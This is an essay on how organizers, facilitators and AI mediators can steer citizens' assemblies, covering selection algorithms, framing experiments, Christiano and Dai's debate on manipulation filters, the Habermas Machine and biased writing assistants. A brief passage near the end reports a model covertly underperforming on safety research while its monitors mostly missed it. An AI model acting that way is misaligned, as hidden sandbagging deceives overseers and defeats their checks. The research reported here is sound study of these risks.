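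The Netherlands consulted more than 10,000 citizens on climate policy through an online tool, where they compared policies using experts' estimates of what each would do. Experts helped shape both the Dutch and the Irish processes, including the resulting recommendations. In Ireland, the experts' place on the stage may have given their views extra authority, while users of the Dutch tool may not have noticed the experts' choices because the estimates looked like plain facts.

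Newig's *Does Expert Input Unduly Shape Citizens' Assemblies?* reviews 92 empirical studies and concludes that expert influence becomes undue under certain conditions but is not a problem in itself. It is most worrying when time is short, the subject is highly technical, or the organizers choose experts secretly or from a narrow range. Participants judge more independently when they have plenty of time, competing experts and neutral facilitators. Moral reflection could easily be given enough time. Competing experts are harder to arrange, because there is no agreed list of the moral views that deserve a hearing, and whoever draws up the list decides which disagreements participants see.

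### Choosing participants by lot

Choosing participants at random seems to take the decision out of the administrator's hands. In practice, most people decline the invitation, and those who accept are unusual. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, put typical response rates at 2–5%. A simple lottery among the volunteers would produce a panel with too many graduates, for example. Organizers therefore usually select a panel in four steps:

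1. They invite thousands of people at random.
2. Those who are willing to take part join a pool and report characteristics such as age, education and sometimes opinions.
3. The organizers set quotas, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40.
4. An algorithm picks a panel that meets every quota.

Volunteers can't all have the same chance of selection, because the quotas require people from groups that rarely volunteer to have a better chance than others. Older algorithms searched, partly at random, for any panel that met the quotas. LEXIMIN, an algorithm by Flanigan and colleagues, instead looks for the fairest lottery over valid panels. It makes the lowest chance of selection as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. There are too many possible panels to list, so it starts with a few, finds the fairest lottery among them, and repeatedly adds whichever new panel would improve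 fairness most, until no further panel would help.

The choice of selection algorithm can greatly change a volunteer's chance of getting a seat. In one real pool, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats, so an equal chance would have been 6.4% each. An older algorithm gave some volunteers a chance of 0.03% or less, while LEXIMIN gave everyone at least 2.6%. The volunteers with very low chances under the older algorithm tended to have several characteristics that were common among volunteers.

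Even when a fair algorithm selects the panel, the administrator still sets the quotas. Vegetarians might be keen to volunteer for a panel on the moral status of animals, and an administrator who set quotas for age and region but not diet could end up with a panel full of them. A quota for diet would fix that, but the administrator can't set one for every trait that matters, and each new quota leaves fewer valid panels. Some traits that may affect who volunteers, such as willingness to change one's mind, don't appear in any population statistics.

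Quotas for opinions can also be manipulated, because nobody can check what people say they believe. Flanigan, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens’ Assemblies*, give the example of a ten-person climate panel with eight seats for people who are more concerned about climate change and two for people who are less concerned. Of 100 volunteers, 96 are more concerned and four are less. A more concerned volunteer who tells the truth has an 8/96 chance of being selected, or about 8%. One who claims to be less concerned competes with four others for two seats, and has a 40% chance. If selected, that volunteer also takes a seat from the group the quota was meant to protect.

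No algorithm can remove this incentive while keeping the panel representative, but some make it worse. Flanigan and colleagues proved that LEXIMIN can, in the worst case, guarantee a seat to a single liar, because it raises the lowest chances without limiting the highest. Minimizing the highest chance instead makes lying much less useful, but can leave many honest volunteers with no chance at all. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, propose a compromise called Goldilocks, which minimizes

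highest chance / average chance + γ × average chance / lowest chance,

where γ sets how much the low chances matter relative to the high ones. On data from real assemblies, it came close to the best achievable result on both counts. A larger pool also helps, since it lowers everyone's chance and leaves less to gain by lying. That matters most if an outside group tells its supporters what to put on the form, which would let it capture the panel without ever contacting the administrator.

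### What a public lottery can prove

Organizers can hold the final draw in public. For a panel in Michigan, they turned LEXIMIN's output into a list of 1,000 possible panels, numbered 000 to 999, and drew the three digits live from lottery machines. Volunteers could count how many of the listed panels included them. Someone on 47 of them had a 4.7% chance of being selected, and could check everyone else's chances the same way. Baharav and Flanigan found that Goldilocks's output could also be turned into such a lottery with little or no loss.

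Even when the winning panel is drawn at random, the organizers may not have drawn up the list of possible panels impartially. Suppose Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev are competing for two seats. If a coin toss decides between two pairs, Ana and Ben or Chloe and Dev, each person has a 50% chance of a seat. The chances are the same if the pairs are Ana and Chloe or Ben and Dev. An administrator who wanted to keep Ana and Ben apart could choose the second lottery, and nobody could detect this from the individual chances.

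de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, close this gap by giving every valid panel the same probability. Their method is equivalent to drawing names at random, checking the quotas and starting again until a panel meets them all, although the actual algorithm is much faster. Once the quotas are fixed, the organizers have no discretion left over the lottery. It worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems and failed only where there were unusually many quotas. The cost is that individual chances are less equal than under LEXIMIN, unless the organizers add a further step to equalize them.

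None of these methods protects the earlier stages. *Mini-Public Selection* (Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia, 2023) recounts how an employee recruited seven members of the Irish Citizens' Assembly through personal connections instead of following the procedure. Opponents of the assembly's recommendations then questioned whether the assembly had been biased. To rule out such recruitment, someone independent would need to check how the administrator drew the invitation list and whether the people in the pool had received an invitation.

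### Expulsion and exit

An administrator who selects participants fairly can still change the outcome by removing some of them. Suppose a panel of 100 needs a two-thirds majority to adopt a statement that 55 members support and 45 oppose. If the administrator removes 18 opponents, the statement passes with 55 votes out of 82, even though nobody has changed their mind. The threat of expulsion could have a wider effect than expulsion itself, because members who want to stay may stop voicing objections.

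An environment probably needs some power to expel people, such as those who threaten others or secretly work for an outside group. But persistent disagreement can look like disruption. Courts face the same problem with a juror who holds out against the rest. In *United States v. Brown* (1987), a federal appeals court ruled that a judge may not remove a juror if there is any possibility that the request to remove them stems from the juror's doubts about the prosecution's evidence. The rule deliberately favors keeping the juror, because a judge can't look closely into a juror's reasons without intruding on the jury's private discussions. A reflection environment could adopt a similar rule and have someone other than the administrator apply it.

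Members also leave of their own accord. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, note that assembly members often drop out and unbalance the panel, and propose choosing substitutes according to who is likely to leave. Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2026), in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortiton*, try to choose the original panel so that it stays representative after dropouts. Both approaches are useful when people leave because of illness or work, but a substitute for someone who left because they disagreed may match their age and education without sharing their objections.

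There is little direct evidence on whether dissenters leave assemblies more often than others. An administrator could find out by recording members' views at regular intervals and comparing those who left with those who stayed. It could also report the final vote twice, once as cast and once counting the last known views of everyone who had left. In the example above, the second count would be 55 to 45, and the statement would fail.

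Preventing people from leaving would be worse, and the ability to leave may restrain an administrator who needs participants. But how much that ability is worth depends on what people keep when they leave. In Christiano's scheme, Alice could leave a discussion with Bob and still direct her own AI and resources. If a group's conclusions will bind everyone, a member who leaves loses their vote and is still bound by the result. Dissenters in such a group may prefer to stay and keep quiet, so a low dropout rate is weak evidence that participants agree.

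## How framing and facilitation steer the outcome

An administrator who has accepted a fixed agenda and a panel drawn by lot can still steer the group by influencing the people who run its conversations. Most mini-publics, groups of citizens who meet to learn about an issue and make recommendations, do much of their work at small tables. Each table has a facilitator, or moderator, with four main tasks.

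| Task | How a facilitator could use it to steer |
|---|---|
| Opening a topic | Ask "How quickly should we end animal farming?", which assumes that we should |
| Allotting turns | Let the best speaker for one side go last, or cut the other side short |
| Summarizing | Repeat one side's arguments in full and reduce the other's to "some concerns" |
| Recording agreement | Treat silence as consent, or write down two different proposals as one |

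Some organizers use strict rules to limit how much moderators can steer a discussion. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) lists the guidelines that Stanford's Center for Deliberative Democracy publishes for moderators. Moderators may not express opinions, add outside information, ask for a show of hands or correct false statements, and they don't need to bring the group to consensus. The ban on corrections can leave errors standing, but a moderator who could correct people would also decide what counts as false.

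Elsewhere the rules are looser. *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Spada and Vreeland, 2013) reports first-hand observations of weekly meetings of the council that helps set the city budget in Porto Alegre, Brazil. Moderators there interrupted and shouted at participants, and warned that anyone who criticized the city government would get no city money for their projects.

### An experiment with partisan moderators

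Spada and Vreeland tested whether a much milder bias would matter. In autumn 2007, 107 students in a politics course at Yale voted on their own course requirements. The results bound the whole class, and the students did not know they were in an experiment. They first chose between three short papers (option A) and one short paper plus a long one (option B). They then chose between a single final exam on the whole course (A) and a midterm plus a final that did not repeat the midterm's material (B). Before each secret ballot, they discussed the question for 15 minutes in groups of about five.

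A lottery decided whether each group's moderator would stay neutral or favour one of the options. Partisan moderators read out three short scripted statements, at the beginning, middle and end of the discussion, and could otherwise only nod or shake their heads. In one script, moderators favouring the long paper argued that coming up with ideas is the hardest part of writing, so two papers on one idea would be easier than three on different ones.

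| Vote | Neutral moderator | Moderator favoured A | Moderator favoured B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 83% A, 17% B | A gained about 14 points | B gained about 20.5 points |
| Exams | 6.1% A, 93.9% B | B lost 19.8 points | A lost about 6 points, falling to zero |

The lopsided votes limited how large some of these effects could be. A moderator who favoured the three short papers could gain at most 17 points, because 83% of students wanted them anyway. The statistical evidence is clear only for moderators who favoured the less popular option. The moderators didn't change the winner of either vote, and Spada and Vreeland had balanced the number on each side so that they wouldn't. But a shift of 20.5 points in every group would overturn a 70 to 30 majority.

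The scripts combined an endorsement with an argument, so the experiment can't separate students who deferred to the moderator from students who were persuaded by the argument. Persuasion by argument is part of what deliberation is for. The results are also less certain than they look, because Spada and Vreeland did not adjust for the grouping of votes. Each moderator influenced a whole group, and members of a group influence each other, so 107 votes from 24 groups contain less information than 107 independent votes would.

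Other features of the experiment probably made the effect smaller than it would be elsewhere. The students understood the question and cared about it, and the moderators had no power over their grades. The partisan moderators complained that the script kept them from having any influence. They were apparently wrong, which suggests that facilitators are poor judges of how much they steer a discussion.

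A rule about speaking turns mattered almost as much as a partisan moderator. In randomly chosen groups, nobody could speak twice until everyone had had a chance to speak once. In the vote on papers, this rule raised support for the less popular option by about 17 points, whatever the moderator favoured. It had no detectable effect in the vote on exams, perhaps because the minority was too small to benefit. Most people would call the rule fair, and it may well have protected the minority from being talked over. But an administrator who knew which side was in the minority could choose strict turns or open discussion to help or hinder that side, and either choice would be hard to object to.

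### Measuring a facilitator's influence

Outside the classroom, the best evidence comes from São Tomé and Príncipe, an island state off the west coast of Africa. In 2004, its government held a national forum on how to spend the country's money. Citizens met at 56 sites and split into 148 groups of about 15 to 20. The organizers randomly assigned each group a discussion leader from the civil service or a civil society organization. Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006), in *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*, found that differences between leaders accounted for over a third of the variation in what the groups decided.

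This figure is informative because leaders were assigned to groups at random. If organizers chose who led each group, a leader who favours new roads might end up with villagers who already want them, and the group's decision would look like the leader's doing. With random assignment, groups with different leaders differ only by chance and because of what the leaders do, so comparing them gives an estimate of one part of an administrator's steering power.

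Chance alone can make facilitators appear influential, however. If 50 facilitators led three groups each and had no influence at all, some would happen to get three similar groups, and differences between facilitators would on average account for 49/149 of the variation, or about a third. An administrator who ran such a test would therefore have to compare the result with what chance would produce. Humphreys and colleagues did find that leaders had a statistically significant effect.

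It is less clear that leaders moved their groups toward what they wanted. On one question, 71% of groups whose leaders preferred roads between major centres chose those roads, compared with 51% of groups whose leaders preferred village roads. But the researchers asked leaders for their preferences roughly a week after the meetings. Some leaders may have adopted their group's opinion by then, or claimed to share it to look effective. In *Causal Inference with Differential Measurement Error*, Imai and Yamamoto calculated which effects would be consistent with the data if leaders' answers could be wrong in this way. On all five questions they examined, the data alone could not rule out that leaders had no effect. On whether to fund clinics or hospitals, the apparent influence holds only if no more than about 14% of the recorded preferences were wrong. An administrator could avoid this problem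 by asking facilitators for their views before the discussion starts.

Random assignment also can't detect a bias that all facilitators share, because it only detects differences between them. This limitation matters more for administrator capture. If an administrator trained every facilitator to favour the same conclusion, every group would move the same way and the measured influence would be zero. Spada and Vreeland avoided this problem by randomizing what the moderators said as well as where they sat. Someone testing a reflection environment could do something similar by having two rival organizations each train half the facilitators.

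### Whether discussion corrects for framing

Even a facilitator who says nothing partisan has to describe the question, and people's answers depend on the description. In a 1981 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When told that one programme would save 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. When told that 400 people would die under that programme, which is the same outcome, only 22% chose it.

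Most framing effects are smaller than the difference of 0.9 standard deviations or more between the groups in Lyu and colleagues' experiment with moral chatbots, although the measures are not strictly comparable. The average effect was about 0.3 in Anton Kühberger's 1998 review of 136 papers on risky choices, and a large replication project in 2014 found about 0.6 for the disease problem.

Discussing a question can counter the effect of its wording when the group includes people who saw it framed differently. In 2003 the political scientists James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson gave people a newspaper-style article about campaign finance reform that stressed either free speech or the power of special interests. People leaned the way their article did if they did not discuss it afterwards, or if they discussed it only with others who had read the same article. The effect disappeared among people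 in groups that mixed readers of the two articles. Druckman reported in 2004 that mixed discussion also reduced or eliminated framing effects in problems like Tversky and Kahneman's.

Discussion may do little to reduce framing effects when everyone starts from the same wording. In 2009, Kerry Milch and colleagues gave each group a single description of a risky choice and found a framing effect of similar size in groups and individuals. Discussion seems to help mainly by exposing people to another description of the problem. Mini-publics, however, normally give every participant the same briefing, and discussion helps least under those conditions.

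Asking people to justify their answers is a less certain way to reduce framing effects. Spada and Vreeland cite several laboratory experiments in which it weakened them, but Robyn LeBoeuf and Eldar Shafir found in 2003 that it did not. In their experiments, people who enjoy thinking hard were as susceptible to framing as others when they saw one version of a problem, and were more consistent than others only when they saw both versions.

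The two descriptions of the disease programme are equivalent, so anyone whose answer depends on the description has made a mistake, but moral framings are rarely equivalent. One facilitator might introduce embryo research as a search for cures, and another as the destruction of human embryos. Both descriptions are true, and each draws attention to something that may matter. A person who changes their mind after hearing the second may have been manipulated or may have noticed something important. Looking for a neutral wording doesn't solve this problem, because choosing one often means deciding which considerations are relevant. It is easier for an administrator to show people several wordings and check whether their answers change.

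### Doing without human moderators

If facilitators are a risk, software might replace them. In November 2023, researchers in Finland had 671 people, recruited through a random sample of the population, discuss four citizens' initiatives on drugs and fuel prices. In *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode?*, Herne and Grönlund describe randomly assigning participants to meet face to face with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on a platform with automated moderation. The Finnish innovation fund Sitra (2024) reports that these groups had 200, 234 and 237 participants, respectively.

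Opinions moved in the same direction in all three settings, with slight differences in degree. Support rose for legalizing cannabis and fell for lowering fuel taxes, according to Lovio's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament*. Participants also became less polarized in every setting, including in groups without a human moderator. This counts against the possibility, raised by Spada and Vreeland, that groups in such events avoid polarization because professional moderators prefer harmony.

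So careful, neutral moderators probably add little steering of their own, though the experiment could have missed modest effects. A simple comparison of groups this size would often fail to detect a difference of less than about a quarter of a standard deviation. More importantly, everyone received the same briefing materials and could question experts under the same procedure. Any slant in the materials would have pushed all three groups the same way, as would good information, and this design cannot distinguish the two.

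The automated groups ran on Stanford's online deliberation platform, which Gelauff and colleagues describe. It has no moderator character and offers no summaries, so it has much less discretion than a language model that mediates a discussion. Participants queue for 45-second turns, the screen prompts anyone who has been quiet for a few minutes, and the group votes on when to move to the next topic. But automating the facilitator leaves the administrator's discretion almost intact. The administrator writes the agenda, picks which arguments for and against appear on the screen by default, and usually decides their order. The administrator can also observe a group invisibly, stop a participant from speaking, and override the vote on moving on.

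An automated facilitator is easier to test than a human one. The platform skips some of its prompts at random, which lets the designers estimate the prompts' effects. But software can also fail without anyone noticing. From February 2025 to February 2026, an error kept the prompts from appearing, while the platform's records listed them as shown. The error did not affect the Finnish event, which took place earlier. An auditor who read only those records would have concluded that the platform was encouraging quiet people to speak. Auditors therefore also need to check what participants see.

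### How procedures produce agreement

Human facilitators in many assemblies have to turn days of talk into a short list of recommendations. The anthropologist Jannik Schritt observed six mini-publics and concluded that their procedures manufacture much of the agreement they report, calling them "consensus machines" in *The Futures of Deliberative Democracy* (2025). Participants write ideas on cards, facilitators group similar cards together, and everyone sticks dots on the groups they like. The least popular groups drop out, and the cycle repeats. When participants at a table argued for a while without producing a card, the moderator would ask what to write or suggest a keyword. In some cases the organizers wrote part of the final report, sometimes in advance.

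Grouping the cards can decide the result by itself. Suppose 30 people have one dot each to vote with, and their favourite ideas about factory farming are to ban it (8 people), phase it out (7), improve welfare rules (9) or leave it to consumers (6). Each person puts their dot on the group that contains their favourite. Improving welfare rules wins with 9 dots if the four ideas stay separate, but loses if banning and phasing out are grouped together, because that group gets 15.

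| How the facilitator groups the cards | Winner | Dots |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate ideas | Improve welfare rules | 9 |
| "Ban" and "phase out" together, as "end factory farming" | End factory farming | 15 |
| "Phase out" and "welfare rules" together, as "gradual reform" | Gradual reform | 16 |

Both ways of combining the cards are reasonable, and everyone's opinions are the same in both rows. Grouping also makes the result look more like a consensus, since the winner has about half the dots instead of less than a third. Repeated rounds hide minority views in a similar way. If 20 out of 100 people share a view and sit two to a table, their idea can lose at all ten tables, and the full assembly may never learn that a fifth of its members hold it.

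Schritt adds that dots are public, so people tend to follow the crowd, and that time pressure favours ideas that are easy to agree on. These observations are plausible, but they come from watching events without a comparison group, so we can't tell from them how often a slower or less structured process would have reached a different conclusion. The criticism also applies poorly to events like the Finnish one, where participants filled in individual questionnaires before and after the discussion and did not have to agree on anything. There the risk is in how the organizers word the questionnaire.

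### Limiting a facilitator's influence

Spada and Vreeland recommend assigning facilitators at random, partly so that an interest group can't target the tables it cares about. Random assignment also lets individual biases cancel out. If each facilitator shifts support at their table by about 10 points, in a direction that varies independently between facilitators, the average shift over 25 tables would typically be only about 2 points. The pool needs to be diverse, though, because if one interest group supplied all 25 facilitators, the full 10 points would remain. A single group that reflects for months has no other tables to average over, but it could rotate its facilitators or pair two with opposing views. Early facilitators might still have more influence than later ones, for the same reason that the order of topics matters.

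Spada and Vreeland also suggest warning participants that a moderator may influence them, and perhaps letting them practise resisting weak attempts at persuasion. People who expect persuasion resist it better, but they may also resist good arguments, and Spada and Vreeland concede that such practice could make consensus harder to reach. A warning would probably do more against a moderator who openly takes sides than against one who groups cards in a way that suits them. To check the grouping, an administrator could publish the original cards and ask two teams to group them independently. If the two versions produced different winners, participants would know that the grouping had affected the result.

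Rival briefings help counter slanted descriptions. Each expert hearing in the Finnish experiment had one neutral expert and two partisan ones, such as members of parliament or lobbyists, who spoke for and against the initiative. Druckman and Nelson's results suggest also giving participants different briefings before mixing them in discussion. Two rival briefings can still leave out a third view that neither side finds useful, so participants should be able to ask for additional briefings.

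Participants can also write their own conclusions. In early 2025, the University of Turku and the Finnish Environment Institute organized an assembly on household energy. Its members, chosen at random, drafted a public statement that went to government ministries afterward. This approach means the administrator doesn't write the conclusions, but it gives more influence to participants who write well and quickly. A secret vote on each paragraph, with the results printed beside it and space for minority reports, would show readers how much participants agreed with the text.

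## AI systems as filters, advisers and mediators

An attacker's AI can send tailored, persuasive messages to every participant at once, for months, so a human administrator screening them would have to block nearly everything or miss a great deal. Hackenburg and colleagues found that limits on length and pace removed AI's advantage over elite debaters, but such limits also slow down honest correspondents. Protection therefore probably needs AI inside the environment to screen messages, advise participants and help groups agree. Each of these roles gives both the system and whoever configures it some power to steer participants.

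### Can a filter recognize manipulation?

In an online debate with Paul Christiano, Wei Dai asked how people could avoid hostile content without retreating into a bubble of trusted humans and AIs. Christiano answered that attackers usually can't force someone to see a message, so automated systems can examine it first and tell the recipient what effect the sender seems to intend. He added that senders might have to pay a deposit or accept legal liability for harm, which would make attacks expensive even if they are detected late.

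Christiano's main argument is that manipulating people and defending them from manipulation require similar abilities. To manipulate someone, an attacker's AI must predict that a message will change the person's behaviour for a reason the person would not endorse. An equally capable defending AI can make the same prediction, then block the message or attach a warning.

Dai asked about a more patient attacker, whose AI impersonates Dai and talks with Christiano for as long as it takes to convert him to some ideology, keeping each message innocent enough to pass the filter. Dai guessed that a filter might catch this by modelling what the real Dai would say and flagging anything unusual. But people change their minds, so the filter would also need to model how Dai's views might change. If Dai then reached a surprising moral conclusion and wanted to share it, Dai's own AI might warn that Christiano's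 filter would flag the message and could block Dai.

If everyone used such filters, moral views would develop in the directions the filters predicted, regardless of what people thought. A filter fitted to British opinion in 1750 would probably have flagged a call to abolish the slave trade. Dai added that a bad filter could become permanent, because anyone who proposed a better one would look like an attacker trying to weaken it. An administrator could exploit these flaws by changing only how surprising an opinion has to be before the filter flags it.

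Christiano replied that a filter should examine what a message does to its reader, not guess whether the sender is still trustworthy. The filter can explain the error if the message contains a false claim, or help the reader stick to their policy on threats if it contains a threat.

Christiano also gave a more formal argument. Let X be the judgment a person would reach after ideal deliberation, and X′ the judgment they actually reach. The person's AI observes X′ and acts on its best estimate of X. If the AI has all the information the attacker has, the attacker can't push that estimate in a predictable direction. For example, if a message will raise the weight someone gives to fish by 10 points whatever the merits, the AI can subtract 10.

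Christiano listed several complications, including that nobody has defined ideal deliberation and that deferring to a person is different from treating their judgment as evidence. The second matters a lot for administrator capture because the defence works by having the AI act on something other than what the person says. If someone sincerely comes to care about fish, their AI might discount that concern, and whoever decides how much to discount it gains power to steer the outcome.

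Dai and Christiano both found it hard to deal with an attack that looks like an ordinary conversation about philosophy but is meant to lead the listener to a conclusion the attacker has chosen. In Dai's description, the attack might rest on a philosophical mistake that neither the listener nor the listener's AI can detect, unless someone has worked out which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to philosophical truth. Christiano modelled the attacker as an AI that drafts several things a sincere person might say, then sends whichever one moves the listener furthest toward the chosen conclusion.

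Suppose sincere messages push the listener toward or away from the conclusion at random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one point. An attacker who always sends whichever of five drafts pushes hardest toward the conclusion moves the listener about 1.2 points per message on average. Four such messages move the listener about 4.7 points, while four sincere ones would move the listener more than 4 points toward the conclusion only about 2% of the time. The filter would therefore soon flag the attacker's messages as suspicious, as Christiano expected.

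But this assumes the filter has good evidence that sincere arguments balance out. If the conclusion is correct, sincere arguments might favour it by 1.2 points on average, producing much the same pattern. Unlike the attacker, the filter has no access to the discarded drafts. Christiano conceded this difficulty but thought it would arise only when the right answer depends on information that other people have and one's own AI lacks, or when there is some other reason to defer to a process that includes other people. Group reflection probably often fits that description, since learning from others is a large part of its purpose.

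An administrator could require every AI that writes to participants from inside the environment to file its rejected drafts. Outside attackers would not comply, so their messages might need stricter limits. Christiano preferred to put off moral deliberation until the dangerous period had passed, although people might keep arguing online and tell their AIs not to protect them. Christiano thought the general problem of AI manipulation was not especially hard in principle, but might be too hard for civilization to cope with.

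### Advisers have no neutral setting

An adviser that explains every argument fairly may still carry some of the same risk as a filter. Gloor points out that even a "value-neutral" adviser has free parameters that someone has to set.

Suppose a participant asks an AI adviser whether it is wrong to eat fish. The adviser could start with evidence about pain, with a theory of rights, or by asking what the participant already believes. It could give every school of philosophy equal time, or give more time to those with more supporters or better arguments. All of these choices are defensible and none openly favours a conclusion, but they could lead the same person to different conclusions.

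Administrators can also configure an AI adviser that mostly prompts people to think for themselves. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some participants reflected with an AI before a group discussion. Their positions moved by an average of 0.42 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.30 in a static version of the exercise and 0.24 in a control group. The control group then moved more during the discussion. According to the paper, the early movement could be genuine reflection or unwanted steering. The averages count movement in either direction, so they can't show whether the AI pushed everyone one way or helped people move in different directions. Comparing the direction of movement under differently configured AIs would help distinguish reflection from steering.

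AI can also affect people's views while it helps them write. This matters for groups that draft their own conclusions so that the administrator doesn't do it for them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant set up to argue for one side. These people were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant (Waldron, 2023, *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*), and significantly more likely to report the same opinion afterwards.

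A March 2026 follow-up tested biased autocomplete in two experiments with 2,582 participants and again found that attitudes moved toward the AI's position (abstract in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*). The shift was roughly half a point on a five-point scale and occurred even when people did not accept the suggested text, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that explaining the bias to participants, before or after the task, did not reduce its influence. This weakens the case for simply warning participants, which Spada and Vreeland recommended for human moderators.

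*Reactive Writers* (2026) reports that people who write with AI spend less effort retrieving their own ideas and more on evaluating and developing the ones it suggests. An administrator who supplies the writing tool could therefore influence what participants think about, even if they reject most of its suggestions. The study used deliberately biased assistants, so an ordinary one would probably have a smaller effect.

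### The Habermas Machine

The best-known AI mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Its name refers to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 participants. Each question took about 15 minutes:

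1. The members of a small group, usually five people, privately write their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many statements that might express common ground.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predictions.
4. Members rank the leading drafts themselves and privately criticize the winner.
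5. The machine uses the critiques to produce new drafts, which members rank in turn. They then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The researchers compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six. One randomly chosen member of each group served as the mediator, with training and the promise of a generous bonus for winning statements. Participants preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time. Its statements were about 20% longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after an adjustment for length. A separate set of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion, but saw no difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The human mediators were ordinary participants who could not revise their statements after critiques, so professionals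 with more time might have done better.

Critiques seem to give participants some real influence. Among another 1,692 people, 64% to 68% preferred the revised statement to the original, depending on the cohort. They might have preferred it only because they had worked on it, so Tessler and colleagues ran a further test with 245 people who all wrote critiques. Participants ranked revised statements higher when the machine received their critiques than when it did not.

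The process also changed people's minds. Groups were less divided after mediation, but not after only exchanging opinions. In a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of UK residents, different groups tended to move in similar directions on controversial issues. The researchers concluded that biases in the AI did not cause this. That conclusion depends heavily on their checks, because a biased AI could also have moved the groups in similar directions.

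*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the machine's voting rule as a transparent lever that controls how much different perspectives count. Suppose the second model predicts that five people would rate three statements on a scale from 1 to 7 as follows.

| Statement | Predicted ratings | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban factory farming within ten years | 7, 7, 7, 2, 1 | 4.8 | 1 |
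| Tighten welfare rules every year | 6, 6, 5, 5, 3 | 5.0 | 3 |
| Treat animals and farmers with respect | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4 |

A ranked vote like the Habermas Machine's would select the ban, because three of the five people prefer it to each alternative. A rule that maximizes average satisfaction would select the welfare rules, and one that protects the least satisfied person would select the third statement, which commits nobody to anything. Experiments with an earlier version of the system used the last two kinds of rule.

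Publishing the voting rule would not fully tell participants how much their views count. The same 2026 paper reports that the machine weighted majorities and minorities in proportion to their size after reading the opinions, but tended to give minorities extra weight after reading the critiques. Some people would welcome the extra weight, but the voting rule alone did not produce it.

An AI mediator has one advantage over a human one in that it can process the same opinions again under different settings. An auditor could run a group's opinions and critiques through every configuration the rules permit and see how much the statement changes. This would come close to measuring steering power with the participants held fixed, although it would not show how they would have reacted to the other statements.

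### Live facilitators and AI representatives

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues for a larger role for AI. Language models can summarize thousands of contributions, translate between languages as people talk, and help participants express views they struggle to put into words. These are large benefits for a reflection environment meant to include more than a few hundred people. Tests of live AI facilitation have been less encouraging.

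In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 675 people discussed, in groups of three, how to divide real donations among charities. Each discussion lasted five minutes, and some had an AI facilitator. The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but they changed where the money went. The Global Fund for Women's share was 5.5 percentage points lower with a facilitator designed to correct problems in the discussion, and 3.8 points lower with one that mainly summarized. Nobody had instructed either facilitator to disfavour this charity. The transcripts suggest that facilitators made participants' unusual proposals more prominent by repeating them.

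The researchers had not planned this analysis. With nine charities and two facilitators, some differences would appear by chance, though probably not ones this statistically clear. Participants preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive, although speaking turns were no more equal than before. Their satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a facilitator is neutral. In a smaller study with a less specific prompt, a facilitator running on GPT-5 mini wrote nearly six times as many words as the three humans combined.

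Even a model's developer may not know about its biases. OpenAI's November 2026 report *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* found that GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. According to the report, OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed this, and the exact cause was still unknown.

AI does not always have much influence on a group. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with 24 groups in Korea, each with three senior members and one junior. In some groups an AI argued against the emerging majority, and in others it passed on the junior member's views. Across all conditions, including groups without AI, 80% of decisions matched what the seniors wanted. When the AI passed on their views, juniors participated more but felt less safe, because seniors discounted messages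 that appeared to come from a machine. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect, but it suggests that an AI mediator can't easily make up for differences in rank.

AI can also represent people who are absent. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where each user's AI agent interviews them, keeps notes on their views and takes part in discussions for them. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike (average similarity 0.745, where 1 is the maximum) than opinions they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase.

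The similarity probably isn't a quirk of one model, because agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as alike. This comparison is tentative because it includes only 33 opinions from topic interviews. But if the model's own view sometimes replaces the user's, an apparent majority of participants could partly be one model's opinion counted many times. Users could correct their agents at any time, yet only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the platform had ever revised one.

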